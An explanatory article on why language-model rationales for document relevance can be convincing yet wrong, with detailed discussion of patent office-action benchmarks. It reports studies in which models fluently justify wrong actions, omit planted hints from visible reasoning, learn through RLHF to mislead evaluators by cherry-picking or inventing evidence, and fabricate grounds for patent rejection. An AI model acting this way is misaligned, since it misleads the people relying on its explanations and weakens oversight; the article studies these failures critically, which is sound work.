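# Convincing but wrong: when language models' explanations of document relevance contradict expert judgement

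## What a relevance explanation is, and how it can be wrong

A relevance judgement is a decision on whether, or how far, a document meets a stated information need. Search engines make these decisions roughly and in bulk when they rank documents. People make them by hand when they check an engine's results, or when the stakes are too high to rely on a ranking. Large language models now do some of both jobs and, unlike older ranking software, can also write down a reason. This reason, called a rationale, may be free text or passages picked from the document. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) sets out a scale of ways to divide the work between people and models. At one point on the scale, a model produces a judgement with an explanation, and a person accepts or rejects it. This only works if the explanation helps the person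 tell good judgements from bad ones.

Suppose a patent application claims a bicycle lamp with a battery, a motion sensor, and a controller that dims the lamp once the bicycle has stood still for thirty seconds. The claim is the sentence that defines the invention, and each component, step or property in it is a claim feature. The examiner compares the claim with the prior art, meaning everything made public before the filing date. One earlier document describes a bicycle lamp with a battery, a motion sensor, and a controller that brightens the lamp when the rider brakes. A language model answers that this document discloses the invention, and explains that it shows a battery-powered bicycle lamp whose controller varies the brightness in response to a motion sensor. That description is accurate and sounds expert, but the examiner would reject the model's verdict, because a document takes away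 a claim's novelty only if it discloses every feature, and this one doesn't disclose dimming the lamp after thirty seconds at a standstill.

### Plausible, faithful, correct

The lamp rationale is plausible, meaning that a reader finds it convincing, but it is not correct, because its verdict fails the examiner's criterion. Nobody can tell from the text whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what led the model to its verdict.

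The distinction between the first and last of these properties comes from general work on explaining machine predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can persuade whether or not the model was right. Correctness needs a separate term because it depends on the document and the expert's criterion, not on the reader's impression or the model's computation.

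Small changes to the lamp case show that a rationale can be faithful, correct or plausible without being the other two. Suppose the model answered yes only because the texts share vocabulary, and explained that the document is relevant because both texts mention bicycle lamps, sensors and controllers. This rationale is faithful, but it would convince no examiner and the verdict is still wrong. Now suppose the model answers no because the document was at the bottom of a list, but explains in garbled half-sentences that no timer appears anywhere. That rationale is correct, but it persuades nobody and misstates the reason for the answer. The original smooth paragraph, if shared vocabulary again produced the yes, is plausible but neither faithful nor correct.

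Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical terms may convince a layperson even when a doctor sees the flaw in the reasoning. So a rationale can look fine to the person who runs a search tool but poor to the specialist the search was done for.

Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it cannot measure faithfulness, because people who knew how the model reached its verdict would not need the explanation. They also object to using people's performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, though the highlights reflect nothing of how it decides. They doubt that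 any explanation will be perfectly faithful, and ask researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is.

### Where the rationale comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes each token from all the text before it. So it matters whether a developer asks for the verdict or the reason first.

If a model gives its verdict before its explanation, the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict, and the model's task becomes justifying an answer already given. Models do this readily. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) gave three language models 20 cases each in which an automated agent had taken a demonstrably wrong action, and asked for an explanation. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each fluently justified the error in 16 cases and Gemini did so in 19, typically by presenting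 it as caution about cost or as following a forecast. Twenty cases are too few to rank the models, and GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, but chance is unlikely to explain the high rate in all three.

Other systems write the reason before the verdict. A reranker is a model that reorders the documents a simpler search has found, and *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) distinguishes rerankers that only output a score or an order from those, such as Rank1, that write out reasoning before they score. This reasoning can affect the verdict, but how much depends on the system. When Jedidi (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, switched off the written reasoning in such a reranker, the ranking improved, so the model did not need its stated reasons to rank well. *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) describes a reranker in which the content of the reasoning does matter, since substituting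 reasoning written for a different question lowered recall in the top three results by 5.88 points. Yet deleting the verbatim quotations from the reasoning, which a careful reader would check, changed that score by less than 0.1 points.

A third design has the model extract passages instead of writing prose. The pipeline in *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) first predicts whether a document is relevant and, only if it is, asks for the exact excerpts that make it relevant. The excerpts may even come from a different model than the one that predicted relevance. Readers can check quoted passages against the document, but the passages still do not show what produced the label. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models may still predict a sentiment after every word that carries sentiment has been removed.

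### Can a model explain itself at all?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model cannot, in principle, explain its own output. When asked for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts further tokens that fit the request. To explain the mechanism behind the original output, it would have to draw on the training data, the model's parameters or the activations (the internal numerical states) that produced that output. If the model has no access to this information when it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it. The same problem arises when a single prompt asks for both answer and explanation, because the explanation is still not grounded in the mechanism. Sarkar proposes calling such texts "exoplanations", since they stand outside the thing they seem to explain, and recommends using them to provoke critical thought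 in the reader.

When a model explains its answer in the same conversation, it has some access to the computation that produced the answer. In the transformer design behind most current models, the computation of each new token draws on internal states at earlier positions, including those from which the answer came. Several experiments find that models make a little use of this access. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained various models to predict a target model's internal procedures, and the target explained itself better than other models could, including more capable ones.

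That result needed special training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanations that models give when simply asked. Each model received a case, such as a patient profile, and gave a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. A second model then predicted the first one's answer to a slightly different case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain, so a rise from 80% to 84% scores 0.2. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Models' own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests some self-knowledge.

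The same study found that 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predicting model that read them got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men, citing a principle of not intervening, but swerved when the sexes were swapped. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access to inner states mixed. That seems fair, and "impossible" is too strong. Sarkar's practical warning still holds, because a reader who sees only one rationale cannot tell whether it is one of the misleading ones.

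### Stated reasons against actual causes

Researchers can get closer to the cause of a model's answer by planting a possible cause in the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models (models with publicly downloadable parameters that write out a long train of thought before answering) 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints, such as a user's suggested answer or a clue in the metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By a keyword count, the private thinking text mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the visible answer in about 28.6%. Young interprets the gap as evidence that models recognise the influence and suppress it, but a keyword count cannot establish suppression, because short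 answers leave many things out. The reason for the omission hardly matters to someone using a search tool, who often sees only the visible answer.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), which covers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 among others, found that newer models' explanations also omitted some factors that substantially changed their decisions.

A model may also keep writing out its reasoning after it has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict the final answer while the model was still reasoning. They compared these with a monitor, a second language model that saw only the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the monitor could. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved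 together, which is consistent with the model working out the answer as it wrote. The contrast was weaker in the other large model they tested, GPT-OSS 120B. Relevance judgements probably include both kinds of task, since recognising that two texts concern bicycle lamps is close to recall, while checking a long claim against forty pages takes more reasoning. This is a guess, because neither experiment included a relevance task.

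The finding most like the lamp case involves no planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to both questions about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned from hemispheres in one answer and argued in the other that "south of" has no useful meaning between continents. Each argument looks acceptable alone, and the problem is visible only when the two answers are compared. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this way on about 13% of pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, on 0.04%, so better models can nearly eliminate this particular failure.

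Even when reasoning does affect a model's answer, its text is a poor guide to which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) resampled small Qwen3 models from each step of the models' mathematical reasoning to measure how the probability of the final answer changed. In one solution, two nearly identical sentences announced a search for an error, but only one changed the probability, raising it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to identify the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best performance the data allowed.

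All these tests measure faithfulness indirectly, and their measures disagree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem. The percentages are best read as evidence that unfaithful reasons are common enough to matter, not as estimates of how often a search tool would give them.

### Why a wrong rationale can read so well

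Training on human approval is the candidate cause with the best evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of convincing text, the model learns to write more convincingly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Training raised their approval of the model's answers by 6 to 9 points, depending on the reward model, but barely changed how often the answers were correct. Among answers that were wrong both before and after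 training, the share that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% under the other. The trained model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence.

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 model to write a few pointers to help readers judge whether a person or a machine wrote a short post. Readers scored 50.2% without pointers and between 51.2% and 55.2% with pointers from five methods, one of which was training on human preferences. When the model was instead trained on whether readers decided correctly, they scored 63.8%. Training a model to write explanations people like is evidently different from training it to write explanations that help them decide.

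Automatic reward models also introduce distortions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that they favoured structured responses 89.5% of the time and differed from the human majority in more than half of comparisons involving jargon or vagueness. Such a model would likely over-reward a rationale written in confident patent vocabulary.

The mechanism has been demonstrated for question answering and code, on small models. None of these studies trained or tested relevance rationales, so extending the finding to them is an inference, though a small one. Preference training also doesn't account for the whole problem. Arcuschin and colleagues found more contradictory pairs in Llama 3.1 70B, which had not had such training (3.25%), than in the related Llama 3.3 70B, which had (2.09%).

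Another suspected cause is that the model treats a shared topic as enough to meet the expert's stricter criterion. Faggioli and colleagues give the example of the question "do lemons cure cancer?" A page that recommends lemons matches the topic perfectly, but an assessor should still mark it non-relevant because it is unlikely to be true. The topic match is also near perfect in the lamp case, which gives the model plenty of true sentences to use in its rationale. Faggioli and colleagues raised this as an open question about models and did not measure it. It does not apply to every model, since GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini were very strict about relevance in *LLMs as Assessors*.

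The task itself is also asymmetric, because a writer can argue that a document discloses a feature from one passage read generously, but must check the whole document to establish that it does not. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect support. The researchers gave models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines missing, and asked which lines had been removed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall (both explained below). When the researchers instead inserted foreign lines into poems, all three models tested scored about 99.5%. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where text is missing. These were the models of mid-2025, and spotting a dropped line of verse is quite different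 from noticing that a patent never mentions a timer. The idea that this asymmetry explains wrong relevance rationales is therefore still a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

### What the expert decides

Different kinds of experts answer different questions about a document. A relevance assessor, who builds test collections for search research, reads a topic description and decides whether a document meets it, often on a graded scale. Faggioli and colleagues cite one collection in which judging more than 86,000 documents for 50 topics took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000. A lawyer who reviews documents for a lawsuit decides whether each one falls under the other side's request, and whether it is privileged and may stay private. Lawyers given the same documents often disagree.

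A patent examiner applies the narrowest test of the three. Chikkamath, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs. Google Gemini*, describe the codes that examiners at the European Patent Office attach to the documents and paragraphs they cite in a search report:

| Code | What the cited text does to the claim |
|---|---|
| X | Counts against novelty or inventive step on its own |
| Y | Counts against it only in combination with other cited text |
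| A | Gives technical background and affects neither |

Inventive step is the requirement that the invention not be obvious. The brake-light document cannot take away the lamp's novelty, so the examiner would mark it X only if they thought the thirty-second timer obvious from that document alone. They might mark it Y in combination with a second document about timers, and otherwise A. "Relevant" covers all of these outcomes, so a model could truthfully call the document relevant and still be useless to an examiner who needs to know whether it defeats the claim.

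### Measuring the disagreement

Suppose an expert and a model judge the same 100 documents. The expert marks 10 as relevant, and the model marks 25, including 8 of the expert's 10.

| | Expert: relevant | Expert: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: relevant | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| Model: not relevant | 2 | 73 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 8 + 73 = 81 documents, so raw agreement is 81%. This is lower than the 90% agreement a model would reach by marking nothing relevant.

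Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the two marked documents independently, at their own rates of 10% and 25%, both would mark 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5% of documents relevant and 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5% not relevant, so they would agree on 70% by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.81 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.37. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, so the model that marks nothing relevant gets 0.

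| Measure | Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (Jaccard index) | Of the documents that either calls relevant, how many do both? | 8 / 27 | 0.30 |
| Precision | Of the model's relevant documents, how many does the expert accept? | 8 / 25 | 32% |
| Recall | Of the expert's relevant documents, how many does the model find? | 8 / 10 | 80% |

Precision matters most for rationales. If the model explains only the documents it marks relevant, it writes 25 rationales, and 17 of them support a label that the expert rejects. All 17 may read as well as the other 8. The two relevant documents that the model missed get no rationale, so a person who checks the explanations won't find them.

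The proportions worsen as relevant documents become rarer, and in a prior art search they are normally rare. If the model's error rates stay the same but the expert's 10 relevant documents are among 1,000 instead of 100, the model still finds 8 of them but also marks 187 others as relevant. Of its 195 rationales, 96% support a verdict that the expert would reject.

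## Draft patent office actions: professional style, unsound decisions

An office action is a patent examiner's written decision on an application, with reasons. It lists the rejected claims, the legal ground for each rejection and the earlier documents that support it. If the examiner finds no fault, the office action is a notice of allowance. An applicant can answer a rejection with arguments, narrower claims or both, and the exchange continues until the examiner allows the claims or the applicant gives up. A model that drafts an office action has to judge the relevance of each earlier document and defend that judgement at length. For past applications, the public record shows what the examiner decided.

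*PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) turned such records into a test. It collected 480 recent US applications with their full correspondence, including 1,075 office actions, and had ten models write office actions for the same claims. In one version of the task, the models got no prior art and had to rely on their training. In another, they got the references the examiner had cited, along with others the applicant had submitted and the examiner had considered. In the third, they got ten documents, about half from the real file and half from a keyword search, and had to work out which ones mattered.

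A program checked whether each draft reached the same decision as the real office action. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then served as an LLM judge (a language model used to grade documents or another model's output). It compared the two texts and scored the draft from one to ten on each of five criteria. One criterion, soundness, was whether the conclusion and reasoning held up against the real office action. The others were clarity, completeness, language style and constructiveness (useful guidance to the applicant).

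### High marks for style, low marks for soundness

With the examiner's references supplied, GPT-5-mini scored 7.84 for style and 7.77 for clarity, but only 3.07 for soundness. Its decision matched the real one in 50.0% of cases. Other models show the same pattern:

| Model | Style | Clarity | Soundness | Decision matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 7.84 | 7.77 | 3.07 | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.60 | 7.21 | 2.60 | 46.4% |
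| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.42 | 7.43 | 2.39 | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.09 | 5.26 | 1.78 | 45.6% |

Notices of allowance made up 44.6% of the real office actions, so a program that always allowed the claims would have come close to a 50% match. GPT-5-mini writes far better than Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, but its decisions were right only 4.4 percentage points more often (bottom row). All ten models were small or already behind the frontier when the paper appeared, so the figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

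The scoring rules explain part of the gap. They capped soundness at 3 whenever the draft's decision differed from the examiner's, which applied to about half of GPT-5-mini's drafts. But the cap can't explain the whole gap, because even if the judge had given zero to every draft with the wrong decision, those with the right decision would have averaged only about 6.1. The rubric assigns 7 to 9 to a correct decision with minor issues, so the reasoning was often flawed even when the decision was right.

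Wang and colleagues also had three experts score 100 of the office actions and 100 other documents without knowing which model had written them. The experts were doctoral students in intellectual property, not practising examiners. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.68 (Pearson's r, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship), not far below the 0.73 among the experts. On a measure that compares only rankings, the judge agreed with the experts no better than a simple check of whether the decision was right (0.448 against 0.449). Similarity of wording to the real document reached only 0.135, so a draft worded like the examiner's is not much more likely to get a high score from an expert.

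Correlation also doesn't measure the level of the scores, so a judge that added two points to every expert score would still correlate perfectly. The experts gave GPT-5-mini's office actions 5.65 for style, 4.50 for clarity and 2.42 for soundness, so they rated the writing lower than the judge did. The gap between style and soundness was 3.2 points in the experts' scores, compared with 4.8 in the judge's, and it was roughly three to four points for all seven models that the experts scored. The averages for individual models are rough because each is based on only about 14 office actions.

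The confident tone came partly from the prompt. It required a formal, authoritative style and standard office-action phrases, and it forbade disclaimers, requests for more data and any mention of lacking access to sources. It also instructed the models to state reasonable assumptions where information was missing and then proceed. The models could therefore flag an assumption, but the prompt did not ask them to say how sure they were of the decision. Asking for this might have made the drafts less misleading, even if the decisions were no better.

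### Invented grounds for rejection

When the real examiner had allowed the claims, the models often rejected them and described conflicts with the prior art that did not exist, even though the prompt told them not to assume a rejection merely because they were playing an examiner. Llama 3.3 70B did worst, matching the examiner's decision in only 9.7% of cases with the examiner's references. In 37% of its errors, it labelled a non-final rejection as final, which is a mistake about the stage of the procedure rather than about the invention.

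The errors varied with the part of US patent law that the models invoked:

| Provision | What it requires | Violation fabricated | Violation missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| §101 | A kind of invention that the law allows patents on | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| §102 | Novelty | 47.5% | 40.3% |
| §103 | Non-obviousness | 47.6% | 7.6% |
| §112 | Clear claims and an adequate description | 60.0% | 19.9% |

The paper does not define the fabrication rate precisely. It is probably the share of alleged violations that the examiner had not raised, since that fits the models' overall precision of about one half. The low miss rate for obviousness, 7.6%, is weak evidence of skill, because a model that alleges obviousness nearly every time will seldom miss a real case. For §101, both the fabrication rate and the miss rate are high. It was also the rarest ground, at about 5% of the real rejections, and that alone raises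 the share of false alarms.

One draft in the paper's appendix, for an application on a telescopic support leg, contains an invented ground for rejection. The model, which had no prior art, rejected claims 1 to 10 as indefinite. The stated reason was that the specification, the part of an application that describes the invention in detail, did not enable a skilled person to make and use it. But enablement is a separate legal requirement from definiteness. More seriously, the model had been given only the claims, not the specification. The draft for a later round states that the applicant has cancelled claims 1 to 12, then rejects claims 1 to 10 again in the same words.

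Other mismatches with the record may be fair disagreements, because the record holds one examiner's decision and examiners differ. In *The Patent Lottery*, Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B play 14 examiners with different settings on 100 cases that applicants had appealed. With neutral settings, the simulated examiners granted the patent or asked for amendments in 41.6% of decisions. Raising strictness alone cut this to 8.0%, and a profile with several lenient settings raised it to 99.5%. The strict profiles were instructed to resolve doubt towards rejection, so the direction of the effect was built in, though its size was not. Jang and colleagues report that the simulated examiners' reasoning also passed their checks for legal coherence, so the same model can evidently write a coherent case for granting or refusing much the same applications, depending on its settings.

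*QuantumNovelty* (Kashani, 2026) also provides weak evidence of over-rejection. Its simulated panels of referees and examiners were stricter than the public record, but the comparison covered only six manuscripts and one granted patent.

### Better references, no better decisions

If the models were weighing claims against prior art, the examiner's references should have made their decisions more accurate, but accuracy rose for only five of the ten models and fell for the other five. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 50.0% to 46.4%. GPT-5-mini matched the examiner in 51.4% of cases with no prior art, 50.0% with the examiner's references and 52.7% with the noisy pool. The references did help with the legal grounds. All ten models cited statutes more precisely with them than with no prior art, and Gemini rose from 46.6% to 56.3%.

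Nobody can establish that an invention is new without looking at what came before, so the 51.4% must have come from something else. The wording of the claims may have helped, as may the correspondence in later rounds, since an applicant who has just narrowed the claims is more likely to get an allowance. Agreement with the examiner's decision is therefore poor evidence that a model compared the invention with the documents it cites.

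The test may be slightly unfair to the models. They seem to have received only summaries or claims of the references, not the full documents that an examiner reads, and the judge had to treat any feature missing from a summary as nonexistent. A model could therefore have lost points for a true statement about something found only in the full document. This would lower the soundness scores somewhat, but it would not explain why decisions were just as good without any references.

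### One application, two drafts

The appendix also prints two drafts for an application about developing video games while people play them. Claim 1 covers a game engine and an "oracle" made up of one or more AI models. The examiner's own text is not printed, but the applicant's reply and the model's second draft reveal part of it. One reference in the file, by an inventor named Ignatchenko, describes a game server that isolates potentially malicious code. Another, by Arnone, describes a game with gambling events. The examiner's first office action and the model's first draft compare as follows:

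| Ground | Examiner | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the claims or description (§112) | Claims 4 and 7 | None |
| Lack of novelty (§102) | Raised, apparently over Ignatchenko | None |
| Obviousness (§103) | Raised | All 30 claims, over Arnone combined with Ignatchenko |

Both texts reject the claims, so a check of the decision alone could count the draft as correct. The draft's printed reasons describe the two references accurately enough, but neither description mentions AI models that help to develop a game. Wang and colleagues comment that models in this version of the task often found relevant documents but then reduced complex technical distinctions to superficial similarities. The bicycle lamp rationale also reduced a technical distinction to a superficial similarity.

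The applicant then amended most of the claims and argued against the rejections. The second draft withdraws the objection to claims 4 and 7, which seems reasonable. It also dismisses the applicant's supposed attempt to describe the claimed features as "notorious well-known". No sensible applicant would argue that, because it would concede that the features were old. But US examiners use such language when they rely on common knowledge, so the model has probably attributed the examiner's position to the applicant.

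The conclusion is worse, because it lists all 30 claims as rejected and then declares claims 1 and 26 "in condition for allowance". The draft has already identified these two as the independent claims, to which the others add further limits. If they were new and non-obvious, the narrower claims that depend on them would be too, and the draft would have no basis for its rejections. Each sentence in the conclusion is ordinary office-action prose, so a reader has to compare the claim numbers to notice the contradiction.

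### Arguing against a rejection

The models did much better when they wrote the applicant's reply. GPT-5-mini scored 8.71 for soundness and answered 90.5% of the examiner's points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 7.66 for soundness. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models are naturally suited to the patent attorney's role but struggle with the impartial reasoning an examiner needs.

A reply should be easier to write than an office action. The office action already lists the claims, documents and objections, so the model does not have to find any defects. The model also has to argue for only one side, whereas an examiner must first decide whether there is a case to make. And the file contained 479 notices of allowance for 480 applications, so the models were nearly always arguing for an applicant who eventually got a patent.

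But the 8.71 and the 3.07 are not on the same scale. For a reply, soundness meant how specifically the text addressed the examiner's points. A reply had no decision to match, so its score was not capped at 3. The judge's instructions included a separate criterion for factual grounding, but the published results do not report it. The experts used the same criteria and also gave replies higher soundness scores than office actions for all seven models they scored. The difference was much smaller than in the judge's scores for GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but larger for the other four. The experts gave GPT-5-mini 5.94 for its replies and 2.42 for its office actions. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2's replies 4.00, far below the judge's 7.66.

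A reply can be specific and still be wrong, and the appendix unintentionally includes an example. The application concerns a modified virus for treating cancer, and the examiner had cited an earlier patent. The summary of that patent describes a virus with a genetic modification at a site called M153 and an added gene for a cytokine, a signalling protein. The model's reply states that the patent does not teach this combination, which is false unless the amended claim specifies a narrower modification. The reply may also misread the objection. In another example involving the same earlier patent, the rejection was for double patenting (claiming an obvious variant of an invention already patented), and the applicant responded by filing a routine legal declaration.

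Models did much worse on a harder test of replies, *PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at PatSnap, which sells patent software, and they prepared the cases and scoring rubrics with the help of 31 professionals, including five senior examiners and fifteen senior patent agents. They gave AI agents (models that use tools over many steps) 40 real office actions from China, the United States and Europe. A reply passed if it scored at least 80 out of 100, the experts' threshold for a usable document.

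GPT-5.6-Sol in Hermes, one of four harnesses (programs that run a model and its tools), had the best result, passing 9 of 40 cases (22.5%). Of the 27 combinations of model and harness, 21 passed none. Some agents never delivered a reply, but GPT-5.6-Sol in Hermes delivered one in every case. In Claude Code, another harness, the same model's replies scored 85.8 for completion and compliance, 31.6 for case understanding and strategy, and 35.5 for argument. They scored only 8.8 for factual and citation accuracy, which is one part of the strategy score.

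The grader was again a language model, and some of the office actions were scanned documents that the agents first had to decipher, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from PatRe. Still, models writing for the applicant also produce responses that are good in form but poor in substance when the rubric covers facts. The claim that models argue better than they adjudicate holds only in the sense that they are better at answering a list of objections than at drawing one up. Their answers can still be wrong, and on this evidence they usually aren't good enough to use.

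### When the agent has to find the prior art

Real examiners have to search for their references. In October 2026, much the same group that built the earlier test published PatEx-Gym, a test that includes this step (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Novel or Not?*). Agents examine 1,000 US applications as first filed, and can search 1,011,901 patents and 52,105 scientific papers by keyword or by similarity of meaning. The search results show only titles, abstracts and bibliographic details, so an agent must open a document to read more. The researchers confirmed that the collection contains every reference that examiners cited in their first office actions on these applications.

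They then traced these references through the agents' work:

| | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3.6-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner's references that appeared in search results | 48.7% | 35.5% | 44.1% |
| References the agent opened | 35.6% | 21.8% | 26.8% |
| References it used in the office action | 32.4% | 19.5% | 24.7% |
| Decision accuracy | 87.0% | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| Report quality (out of 10) | 7.34 | 5.96 | 6.17 |

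Claude Opus 5 was the best of the 13 agents at finding and using the examiner's references, but it selected only 32.4% of them. Another 51.3% never appeared in its search results, and 13.1% appeared but were not opened. It usually used the examiner's references that it opened, so reading the documents was a smaller problem than finding them and choosing which to open.

The 87.0% decision accuracy comes from newer models, but it is not directly comparable with the 50% in the earlier test because PatEx-Gym uses only first office actions. US examiners reject most applications at first, so an agent that always rejected would also do well. Qwen3.6-27B made the most accurate decisions but selected only 19.5% of the examiner's references. Wang and colleagues warn that accurate decisions do not imply a good examination.

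The quality score also needs to be interpreted carefully. One sixth of it rewards the correct file format, and the rest is an average of three LLM judges' scores on the same five criteria as before. Format, clarity and language style therefore make up half of the total, so an office action with perfect form and worthless content could score about 5. The three judges largely agreed on the rankings, but the researchers did not compare them with human experts.

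Missing a document matters largely because the report gives no sign of the gap. Suppose an agent examines the bicycle lamp and finds the document about the brake light, but not an older one that describes a lamp with a thirty-second standstill timer. It reports that the closest prior art has a battery, a motion sensor and a controller but no such timer, and it allows the claim. Everything the report says about the brake-light document is true, and the quotations are accurate, but the decision is wrong because the agent missed the older document. If the agent instead rejects the claim as obvious over weaker references, its decision matches the examiner's, but the applicant may well argue successfully against those references and get a patent that the older document should have prevented.

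Missing two thirds of the examiner's references does not make two thirds of the reports wrong, because another document may show the same thing, and a single one can be enough to defeat novelty. Hu and colleagues tested search using references that examiners at several patent offices had cited against novelty. GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness found only 42.3% of the relevant patent families (groups of filings for the same invention), but it found at least one for 86.3% of the applications. In Hermes, the same model found at least one for only 43.8%, so the result depends heavily on the software around the model.

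In one case from PatEx-Gym, the examiner's reference appeared in the agent's search results, but the agent never opened it and wrote its office action without it. Wang and colleagues could see this because their system logs every query and every document the agent visits. An applicant or supervisor could not have discovered it from the office action alone.

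## Matching patent claims to prior art, feature by feature

An agent can't examine a patent claim properly if it never opens the decisive document, however well it reads. Several research groups have therefore given the model the right document, so that it only has to compare the claim with it. Examiners' files often record this comparison feature by feature, so researchers can check the model's reasons in the same detail.

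### How the novelty test works

To test a claim for novelty, an examiner splits it into features and looks for each one in a single earlier document. If any feature is missing, the claim is new over that document, and the examiner turns to other documents and to inventive step.

*Chapter VI*, the novelty chapter of the European Patent Office (EPO) guidelines, bars examiners from combining two documents. It also bars them from combining two versions of an invention from the same document, unless the document suggests it. The EPO's *Implicit features or well-known equivalents* adds that a document discloses whatever a skilled reader can derive from it "directly and unambiguously", even if it is unstated. For example, a document that describes a use of rubber that plainly depends on its stretch discloses an elastic material, even if the word "elastic" never appears. A document does not disclose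 a well-known substitute that it never mentions, although the substitute may make the claim obvious. The US examiners' manual, which BlueIron IP reproduces, similarly requires one document to contain every element, arranged as in the claim but not necessarily in the same words. A model can therefore go wrong by accepting a passage that is merely similar, or by missing a true match because the wording differs.

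### One wrong feature is enough

Suppose the examiner of the bicycle lamp has a different earlier document, about a lamp that saves power at traffic lights. A model compares it with the claim:

| Feature of the claim | Earlier document | Model's finding | Examiner's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp for a bicycle | Front lamp for a bicycle | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| A battery | Rechargeable cell | Disclosed | Disclosed |
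| A motion sensor | Accelerometer | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| A controller connected to the sensor | Chip that reads the accelerometer | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| The controller dims the lamp when the bicycle stands still | Chip lowers the brightness at a stop | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| It does so after thirty seconds | "After a short delay" | Disclosed | Not disclosed |

The model is right about five features and wrong about the sixth, so its verdict is wrong. A reader who checks one row at random will probably pick a correct one, and the wrong row doesn't look much worse than the others.

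Small error rates also add up. Suppose a model judges each of a claim's six features correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the document discloses all six, the model reaches the right verdict only by judging every feature correctly, which happens in 0.9⁶ = 53% of cases. If one feature is missing, the model reaches the wrong verdict only when it overlooks the gap and judges the other five correctly, which happens in 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 6% of cases. The verdict is right in the other 94%, including about 4% where the model overlooks the real gap but reports another that doesn't exist. Real errors are not independent, but a model that applies the rule strictly will tend to call too many claims novel.

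### FiNE-Patents

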